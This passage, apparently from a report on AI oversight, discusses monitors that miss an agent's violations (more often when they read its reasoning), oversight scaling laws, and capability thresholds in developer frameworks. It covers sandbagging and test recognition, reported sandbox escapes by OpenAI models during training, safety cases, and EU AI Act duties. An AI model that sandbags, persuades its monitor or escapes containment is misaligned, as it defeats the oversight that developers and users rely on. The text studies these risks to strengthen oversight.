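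A monitor could catch every error that people think to plant and still miss the errors that its own family of models tends to make. The company should therefore also test it on the agent's real mistakes, including those discovered only when a supplier complained.

#### A monitor that did worse with more to read

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test in which AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review the work of the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. When the monitor read only the agent's actions, it failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also read the agent's full reasoning, it failed to flag 51%.

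The Brazilian magazine Exame refers to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. This is most likely the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), since the monitor was GPT-6.2 Astra. The card came out on 17 November, a week before the article. According to Exame, it doesn't give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor got worse.

The agent's reasoning may have made its violations sound acceptable, which would fit Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. AISI also points to the risk that models of the same family will fail in the same way. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. But the monitor and the agent were the same two models in both halves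 of the test, so a shared model family can't by itself explain the rise from 19% to 51%, though it may have made the monitor easier to persuade. The figures also leave out false alarms, so they can't show whether the monitor became less able to recognise violations or more reluctant to flag anything.

By contrast, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found that in practical settings, monitors with access to written reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Its experiments included older models such as GPT-5 Thinking, which may partly explain the different results. Written reasoning can help a monitor see what an agent intends, but it can also persuade the monitor to let the agent proceed. Which effect is stronger may vary by agent and task.

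A company could use both monitors, one that sees only actions and one that also sees reasoning, and hold a payment if either flags it. At the rates in AISI's test, the pair would miss at most 19% of violations, because the actions-only monitor alone would catch 81%. But the company would have to deal with false alarms from both.

### When the agent is more skilled than its monitor

Shared blind spots are a reason to choose a monitor from a different family of models, but the alternative may be less capable than the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled how much such a gap matters. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get something past it. Each has a score on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's score is *O* and the other system's is *S*, oversight succeeds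 with probability

1 / [1 + 10^((*S*−*O*)/400)].

An overseer succeeds 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at the particular game rather than general ability. In the model, skill stays flat while a system is too weak to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once there is little left to improve. The overseer and its opponent have separate curves, so in a task that is easier to check than to subvert, an overseer can match a generally stronger system.

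Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. It would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate over the right answer to a question, 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding hidden opponents, 10.0% in finding a flaw planted in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates would be lower against stronger systems.

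These figures allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the task favours the overseer, so that it succeeds 90% of the time against an equal. Against a system 400 points ahead, it succeeds 47% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 74% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 55% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chain succeeds 49% of the time. Adding layers of AI monitors can therefore help up to a point and then make oversight less reliable.

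The percentages aren't forecasts for a finance department, because the games pit the overseer against an opponent that is trying to win, while most of an invoice agent's errors are unintentional. A company can also give its monitor advantages that a general score doesn't capture, such as access to the bank's records. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weaker monitors did better against stronger agents when the monitors had more computing time and could read the agents' reasoning.

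The model is more useful as a warning about upgrades. If the company replaces its agent and keeps the old monitor, the gap between them widens immediately. Using the same new AI model for both jobs closes the gap but increases the risk of shared blind spots. Even a more skilled monitor can miss violations, since the one in AISI's test was newer than the agent and still missed at least 19% of them. An AI model of similar strength from another developer is probably the best compromise. Some checks avoid the problem because they need no skill, such as comparing an account number with an approved list that the agent can't change.

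### What people still have to do

An AI monitor needs evidence of what the agent is doing and a standard to compare it with. Software can collect the evidence, but the responsible people have to set the standard. Claude Code's classifier mostly failed when it had to guess what a user had agreed to, so the manager can make a monitor more effective by saying precisely what she allows. "Recover up to £1,200 and drop no other claims" is much easier to enforce than "sort it out". She also has to update the instruction when the company's priorities change.

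Both foundations can weaken as the agent improves. Help Net Security notes that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behavior until someone updates them. Teams therefore have to test the monitor against each new agent before giving that agent its predecessor's authority. They also shouldn't remove a rule just because it has never flagged anything. A planted case would show whether the rule is useless, broken or meant for a rare event.

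The company probably wouldn't notice from the monitor's log that the monitor was getting worse, because a month without alerts could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the monitor missed its misbehavior. It needs examples that the monitor didn't select. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, people first identified cases by hand, and AISI used these to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. In the finance team, someone can check random payments against suppliers' records for the same purpose, provided they reach a verdict before reading the agent's notes. Someone outside the team should also look for what the monitoring system as a whole misses, since even specialists overlook weaknesses in what they have built. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system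 OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

When a monitor misses something, the action usually goes ahead with nobody looking, so people have to decide which actions are too serious to leave to it. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The manager also has to review the payments that the monitor stops. At the rates Anthropic measured for both stages, it would stop about 113 a month, 33 of them harmful. At five minutes each, they would take her about nine and a half hours, which is manageable. If the monitor broke down and the company fell back on manual approval, she would have to review all 20,000 payments. A better option would be a safe-fail rule that lets through only small payments to long-established accounts until the monitor is working again.

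## Rules triggered by changes in the AI

A monitor that passed its tests with one agent may fail with the next, so the finance team has to decide when to test again. It could use a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which stricter safeguards are required. For example, the company might stop the agent from paying large invoices once the agent manages to send money to an unlisted account in a test copy of the payment system. The team could also retest whenever the system changes, such as when the agent gets a new model, tool, memory or task. Or it could retest on a schedule, such as every quarter, even if nothing seems to have changed.

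Each trigger can miss a change or catch it late. An update can change how the agent weighs speed against fraud prevention without making it more capable, so the agent would not cross any capability threshold. A rule triggered by changes would apply, but only if the company knew about the update, and Lou and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can shift without its users' knowledge. A quarterly test can catch a hidden change, but on average six or seven weeks late. By then, an agent making 20,000 payments a month would have made about 30,000 under its new priorities.

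### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before doctors can use them, but the maker of an AI device may want to improve the software several times a year. Requiring a new application for every significant improvement would make patients wait longer for better software, but if no improvement needed one, the software in use would soon differ significantly from the version the FDA authorised.

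The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA authorises the changes along with the device (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

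Suppose the maker of the tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. Its plan describes the intended change, retraining the tool on images from that scanner. It also specifies the test scans and the share of bleeds the tool must find. The impact assessment covers side effects, such as the risk that the tool improves on the new scanner but gets worse on the old ones. The plan allows the maker to release the retrained tool without a new application only if the tool passes the test.

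The plan covers only the changes it describes, and these have to keep the device within its intended use. The maker would have to go back to the FDA before turning the device into one that diagnoses tumours.

The most useful feature for other industries is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it has a new version to sell. The guidance shows that a regulator can approve a procedure as well as a product, but it doesn't show that devices with such plans harm fewer patients.

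### A new model for the invoice agent

The finance team's company could write a similar plan and have its risk officer approve it:

| Change | Covered by the plan? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model, with the same tools and limits | Yes | Runs the agreed tests, then introduces it in stages |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Yes, if its limits stay the same | Runs the agreed tests |
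| Notes the agent stores about suppliers | Yes, for a month at a time | Compares the agent with a copy that has no notes |
| A new tool, such as access to the contract system | No | Asks the risk officer for a new review |
| A new task, such as chasing customers' debts | No | Asks the risk officer for a new review |
| A model from another developer | No | Asks for a new review, since the old tests may not cover its typical mistakes |

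If the developer releases a new version of the model, the company first tests the agent on false invoices, most of them invented variations on real frauds, in a copy of the payment system that can't send money. If the agent holds all 60 false invoices, it might still fail on up to 5% of such cases, because an agent with a 5% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 60 tests in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the agent would have to hold about 300 false invoices in a row.

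The company then plants errors to test the monitor and the manager with the new version, whose notes may be more persuasive than the old version's. If both do well enough, the agent is allowed to pay only invoices under £500 for two weeks before it gets its old authority back.

The agent's stored notes need different treatment because they change every day, too often to run 300 tests after each change. Comparing the agent with a copy that has no notes isolates the notes' effect. If the copy questions a small discrepancy from the printer and the agent with notes doesn't, the company knows to check the notes.

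Unlike the finance team, a medical manufacturer controls the changes it plans. An AI developer may describe an update to its customers only as "improved", and may retire the old version on a fixed date. If the new version fails the tests, the company may have to take the work back from the agent, so the plan depends on the company being able to process invoices without the agent for a few weeks.

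### Thresholds in the developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models use thresholds mainly for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that could significantly help people who have basic technical training, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The third threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and depends on how much people rely on the AI and what it can access, as well as its abilities. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, including AI research.

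OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May 2026, when it published a separate document about its legal obligations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It also uses early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation.

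Anthropic publishes a record of its revisions, which shows movement in both directions:

| Change to Anthropic's policy | When | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced tests specified in advance, and a fixed safety buffer, with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold | October 2024 | Looser, though harder for a narrow test to mislead |
| Lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six | October 2024 | Looser |
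| Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard must withstand | May 2025 | Looser |
| Introduced public Risk Reports every three to six months | February 2026 | Tighter |
| Stopped promising to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers do | February 2026 | Conditional on competitors |
| Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | April 2026 | Tighter |

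Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. Both conditions require evidence about competitors' plans and unreleased models, which competitors have good reason to keep secret.

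Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on what other developers did.

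GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One advantage of a conditional promise is that outsiders can plan for situations in which it doesn't apply.

### The argument for thresholds

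The case for relying on capability thresholds has three premises:

1. Developers can measure a dangerous ability before it causes harm.
2. The threshold lies below the point at which existing safeguards fail.
3. The developer acts when a model crosses it.

If all three hold, stricter safeguards arrive in time. If any one fails, a threshold can reassure people without protecting them.

The first premise is doubtful if models behave differently in tests. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's concern that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developer wrongly thinks it is below a threshold. It might do so because someone told it to, or to reduce monitoring.

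Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still helped to compare models. But a correct ranking isn't enough for a threshold. If two models' true scores are 70 and 90 but their test scores are 50 and 70, the ranking is right, but a threshold at 80 will miss the stronger model.

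Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, notes that models had scored near the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of research ability. Such a test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

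### How low a threshold has to be

For the second premise to hold, a threshold has to leave room for what happens between tests. Suppose a safeguard fails when a model's ability reaches 100 on some scale. Ability grows by *g* points a month, the developer tests every *t* months and needs *s* months to introduce a stronger safeguard, and the test can understate ability by *e* points. The threshold then has to be no higher than

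100 − *g*(*t* + *s*) − *e*.

If ability grows by 2 points a month, tests are three months apart, the new safeguard takes four months and the error is 5 points, the threshold must be 81 or lower. If growth doubles to 4 points a month, the threshold must be 67 or lower. Faster AI progress can therefore make an unchanged threshold unsafe, even though the safeguard is no weaker. Nobody knows exactly where a safeguard will fail, and Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in 2024 partly because the science of testing was too immature for it to know how large a buffer should be.

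Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much the uncertainty matters. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

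The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because the true figure could be anywhere in that range, a company that acts only when it is confident that progress has doubled would wait, while one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would already have acted. The burden of proof in such a rule therefore matters more than the number in its threshold.

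Experts assessing Anthropic reached different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed already crossed, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

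The verdict matters because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold. In July, the company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but another factor holds overall progress level. That is reasonable for a rule about runaway acceleration, but a chip shortage could keep the rule from applying to models that would have crossed the threshold if chips had been plentiful.

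Developers can rely less on tests of ability by setting thresholds on the loss of oversight. AISI recommends that they measure how exposed they are to such losses. For example, a developer could require stronger containment once a model can solve hour-long problems without writing down its reasoning, even if no one has shown that it could do harm.

### When OpenAI stopped

The third premise, that developers act, has better evidence than it did a year ago. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

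OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

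OpenAI stopped training again in late September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot over the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to restore access once better safeguards justify it, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

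The two pauses show that a leading developer will interrupt expensive work. They are weaker evidence for thresholds, because both came after a model had escaped. OpenAI itself also decided how long to stop and what would justify restarting, and the September escape came little more than a month after it announced the August improvements. A threshold that requires "stronger safeguards" should therefore also require someone to attack those safeguards before work resumes. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its safeguards, they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access.

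Competition continued throughout, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic has, however, delayed releasing models. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during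 training or that staff already use.

OpenAI's newer process, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), addresses that gap. It has three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In research, where OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, the review has to put more weight on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to meet its standards. The review is more useful than a check just before release, because staff can give a model access to real systems months before any customer sees it. However, the reviewers work for the company that wants to move the model on, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI foundation's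 board.

When a developer crosses a threshold, it has to introduce the right safeguard and also keep it working. The blog post on Anthropic's August report mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

### Safety cases and why they should expire

OpenAI's reviews use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Unlike a checklist, a safety case connects the evidence to a conclusion, so a critic can look for the weakest step.

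Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also claims that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's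 internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

An argument that an AI is safe because its abilities are limited weakens as those abilities grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of having harmful aims. If it has them, there is a 1% chance that it could act on them covertly, and if it could, a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.02%. Now suppose a later model has a 50% chance of being able to act covertly. The risk rises to 1%, fifty times as high, although the model is no more likely to have harmful aims and the safeguards are just as good. To bring the risk back to 0.02%, the developer would need safeguards that failed only 0.8% of the time, or much stronger evidence about the model's aims.

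Anthropic has already raised its estimate of misalignment risk, from "very low" in its first Risk Report to "low" in its second. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

A safety case therefore needs expiry conditions, which state when people must stop relying on it. A developer could let the case expire if a new model scored above a set level on tests of covert ability, if the model gained access to new systems, or after six months. The time limit matters because a model might go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its argument.

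Parts of this already exist. METR noted in its review that an early version of Anthropic's argument, written for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also covered future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's current policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But Anthropic doesn't commit to withdrawing a model if the next report is late, so the old argument can stay in force by default.

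One objection to expiry is that developers would renew their arguments by reflex, as users approve permission prompts. If a lapsed case meant shutting down a product with millions of customers, developers would be under enormous pressure to sign a new one. The consequence should therefore be smaller than a shutdown, and automatic. For instance, a model whose case had lapsed could keep answering questions but lose access to the developer's own research systems until someone made the case again.

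### What a company can do without seeing inside the model

The finance team's company can't inspect the agent's internals or check whether the agent is sandbagging, and may not even know which version of the model it is using. The company should therefore rely first on changes it can observe, use dates as a backup, and set thresholds only on things it can measure itself.

The company can ask the developer for 30 days' notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version during that time. A small customer may not get this, but it can still check for changes by running the same 50 invoices through the agent every week and comparing the answers. Agents vary a little from run to run, so the company has to learn how much variation is normal. If two or three answers usually differ from the week before and eleven differ one Monday, the company should treat the agent as new and start the tests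 in its change-control plan.

An agent with memory can become familiar with a fixed set of test invoices, so the company should delete the agent's record of them and replace some of the invoices each quarter. The weekly test also won't catch an update that affects only cases the company didn't include.

The company can base its thresholds on the share of planted errors the team catches instead of trying to measure the agent's general ability. It can also test the barriers around the agent. If the agent manages to alter the approved supplier list in a test copy of the payment system, it may not pay anyone until the company has repaired the barrier. If the number of payments rises by half, the company repeats its tests early.

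The company can also use what developers publish. The prohibition on paying unlisted suppliers assumes that the agent can't break into the payment system. If a developer announces that its next model may have critical cyber abilities, the company has good reason to re-examine that assumption before adopting the model, even if the invoice agent has never tried to break in. The company doesn't need access to the model to do this, but it does need someone whose job includes reading these announcements.

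When the company can't find out enough about changes to the model, it can limit its losses. If the payment system caps the agent's payments to accounts less than three months old at £10,000 a day, a hidden update that goes unnoticed for five working days can cost at most £50,000 through those accounts. That maximum holds whatever changed in the model, as long as the agent can't change the cap or the recorded age of an account.

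## Legal duties of oversight, reporting and audit

The finance team's company can cap its agent's payments, plant errors and retest after every update, but so far these safeguards are voluntary. The main argument for making some safeguards legal duties is that a company under cost pressure can drop voluntary ones.

Legal duties to oversee AI systems come in four kinds, which reveal different things. A duty to provide for oversight requires a company to build controls and name overseers. An inspector can confirm that both exist, but that is weak evidence that anyone would catch an error. A duty to monitor requires someone to collect data while the system is in use, which can reveal trends. A duty to report incidents lets an authority connect failures that seemed like chance to each company, though usually only after harm has occurred. A duty to submit to audit gives an outsider access to evidence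 that the company might otherwise have withheld. Because alignment erodes gradually, monitoring and audit are the most likely to reveal the erosion.

### Four articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are part of regulated products such as medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, education and law enforcement. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that the rules for AI systems apply to AI agents, although agents are not a separate category. It also cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

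An agent that pays suppliers' invoices isn't on the list. But suppose the company's Dublin office uses a second AI agent to rank job applicants. That is a high-risk use, and the Act divides the duties between the agent's developer, which it calls the provider, and the company, which it calls the deployer.

The developer's main duty of oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the duty should become more demanding as an agent gains autonomy.

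The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The Dublin office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the agent. If the office has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the authorities, and stop using the agent.

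Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must actively and systematically collect performance data, some of which may come from deployers, throughout a system's lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter for failures in which one agent's error becomes another's input.

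The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the duty to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule could preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear when a developer updates an agent every few weeks.

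### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
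| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Developers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Assign overseers and monitor use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Monitor after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with little content yet |
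| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The fourth row needs explaining. The amendment postponed only part of the Act, and that part does not include Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, therefore treats both articles as applying since August to AI in regulated products. This reading follows the dates as written. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the requirements that a developer must check its system against under Article 72, so a developer could reasonably argue that it has nothing to check yet.

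Older systems get a further exemption. If the developer puts the first copy of the hiring agent on the EU market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Over the following two years, the agent might accumulate notes about which candidates the recruiters liked, and the recruiters might stop reading applications. Neither is obviously a change in design, so the team could lose much of its alignment without the rules taking effect. The exemption also gives developers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

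The amendment weakened the one duty that applies to every workplace. Article 4 used to require developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. If the invoice agent also worked for the Dublin office, this would be almost the only duty in the Act that helped the people overseeing it.

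### Does oversight have to work, or only be possible?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. On the weaker reading, a developer complies by supplying a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. The stronger reading also requires that oversight can work in practice, so a system that no one can oversee effectively breaks the law even if it has all these features.

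What Article 14 requires depends on what counts as effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires people to intervene when the AI is wrong and trust it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Article 14 covers the first two fairly clearly, since it mentions both stopping the system and detecting anomalies. It can hardly require synergy, because most systems would fail that standard. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

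The stronger reading seems right about design, but it still doesn't require anyone to measure how well the overseers in Dublin perform. A recruiter who is aware of automation bias may also still accept the agent's ranking 200 times in a row.

Article 26 comes closer, because a recruiter who can't recognise a bad ranking lacks the "necessary competence", but it sets no test or pass mark. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart is useful after a failure because it shows who is responsible. Relying on one also fits Green's warning that oversight policies can shift blame to staff without giving them control.

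The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may just agree with it. The Act doesn't specify how many false matches the reviewers have to catch.

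The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that regulation can guarantee that overseers can intervene, but not that they can still tell when to. It recommends that oversight rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. EU rules already require evidence of judgement from many airport screeners, who must retrain if they miss too many of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images.

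### An older rule about automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

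Article 14 will apply because of a system's purpose, even if a person makes every decision. Article 22 already applies to any kind of automated system, but only if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. An applicant whom the Dublin agent rejects without human review can therefore use it. The printing company can't use it over an unpaid invoice, because the right belongs to people, not companies.

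Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person in the process, and an easy way to do so is to have someone click "approve". The World Economic Forum article notes that regulators don't accept this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also did not treat the formal division of roles as decisive. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

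This makes Article 22 unusually relevant to authority drift. If the Dublin office claims that recruiters decide, an applicant's lawyer can ask how often they depart from the ranking. If they never do, the claim looks doubtful, although a low override rate could also mean that the ranking is good. But this scrutiny begins only when someone complains, and rejected applicants seldom know how the decision was made. The rule can therefore expose erosion in a particular case, but it does not provide ongoing measurement.

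### What incident reports can reveal

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. A report made after a serious incident comes too late to be an early warning for the company that files it, but an authority that receives reports from many companies is better placed to detect risks early.

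Suppose 200 water companies use the same AI system to help control their supply, and each has a serious failure once every ten years on average. The authorities would receive about 20 reports a year. If the companies' operators gradually became worse at catching the system's mistakes and failures doubled, each company would have one every five years on average, too few for it to notice a trend. The authorities would receive about 40 reports a year, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. They would learn of the erosion before any of the companies could, though only after about 20 additional failures.

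Incident reporting depends on companies recognising a serious incident when one happens. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) finds the threshold for a serious incident hard to apply uniformly. If one water company reports a two-hour interruption and another reports only those that last two days, their figures can't be compared. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Act's amendment came out in July 2026, only a draft existed.

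A deeper problem is that the 15 days start when the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and erosion weakens their ability to notice it. If the hiring agent begins to rank down applicants who have taken parental leave, and recruiters no longer read the applications, nobody notices and the deadline never starts. An authority that receives no reports can't tell whether a system is safe or nobody is watching it. Article 73 also doesn't require near-miss reports, which aviation safety relies on.

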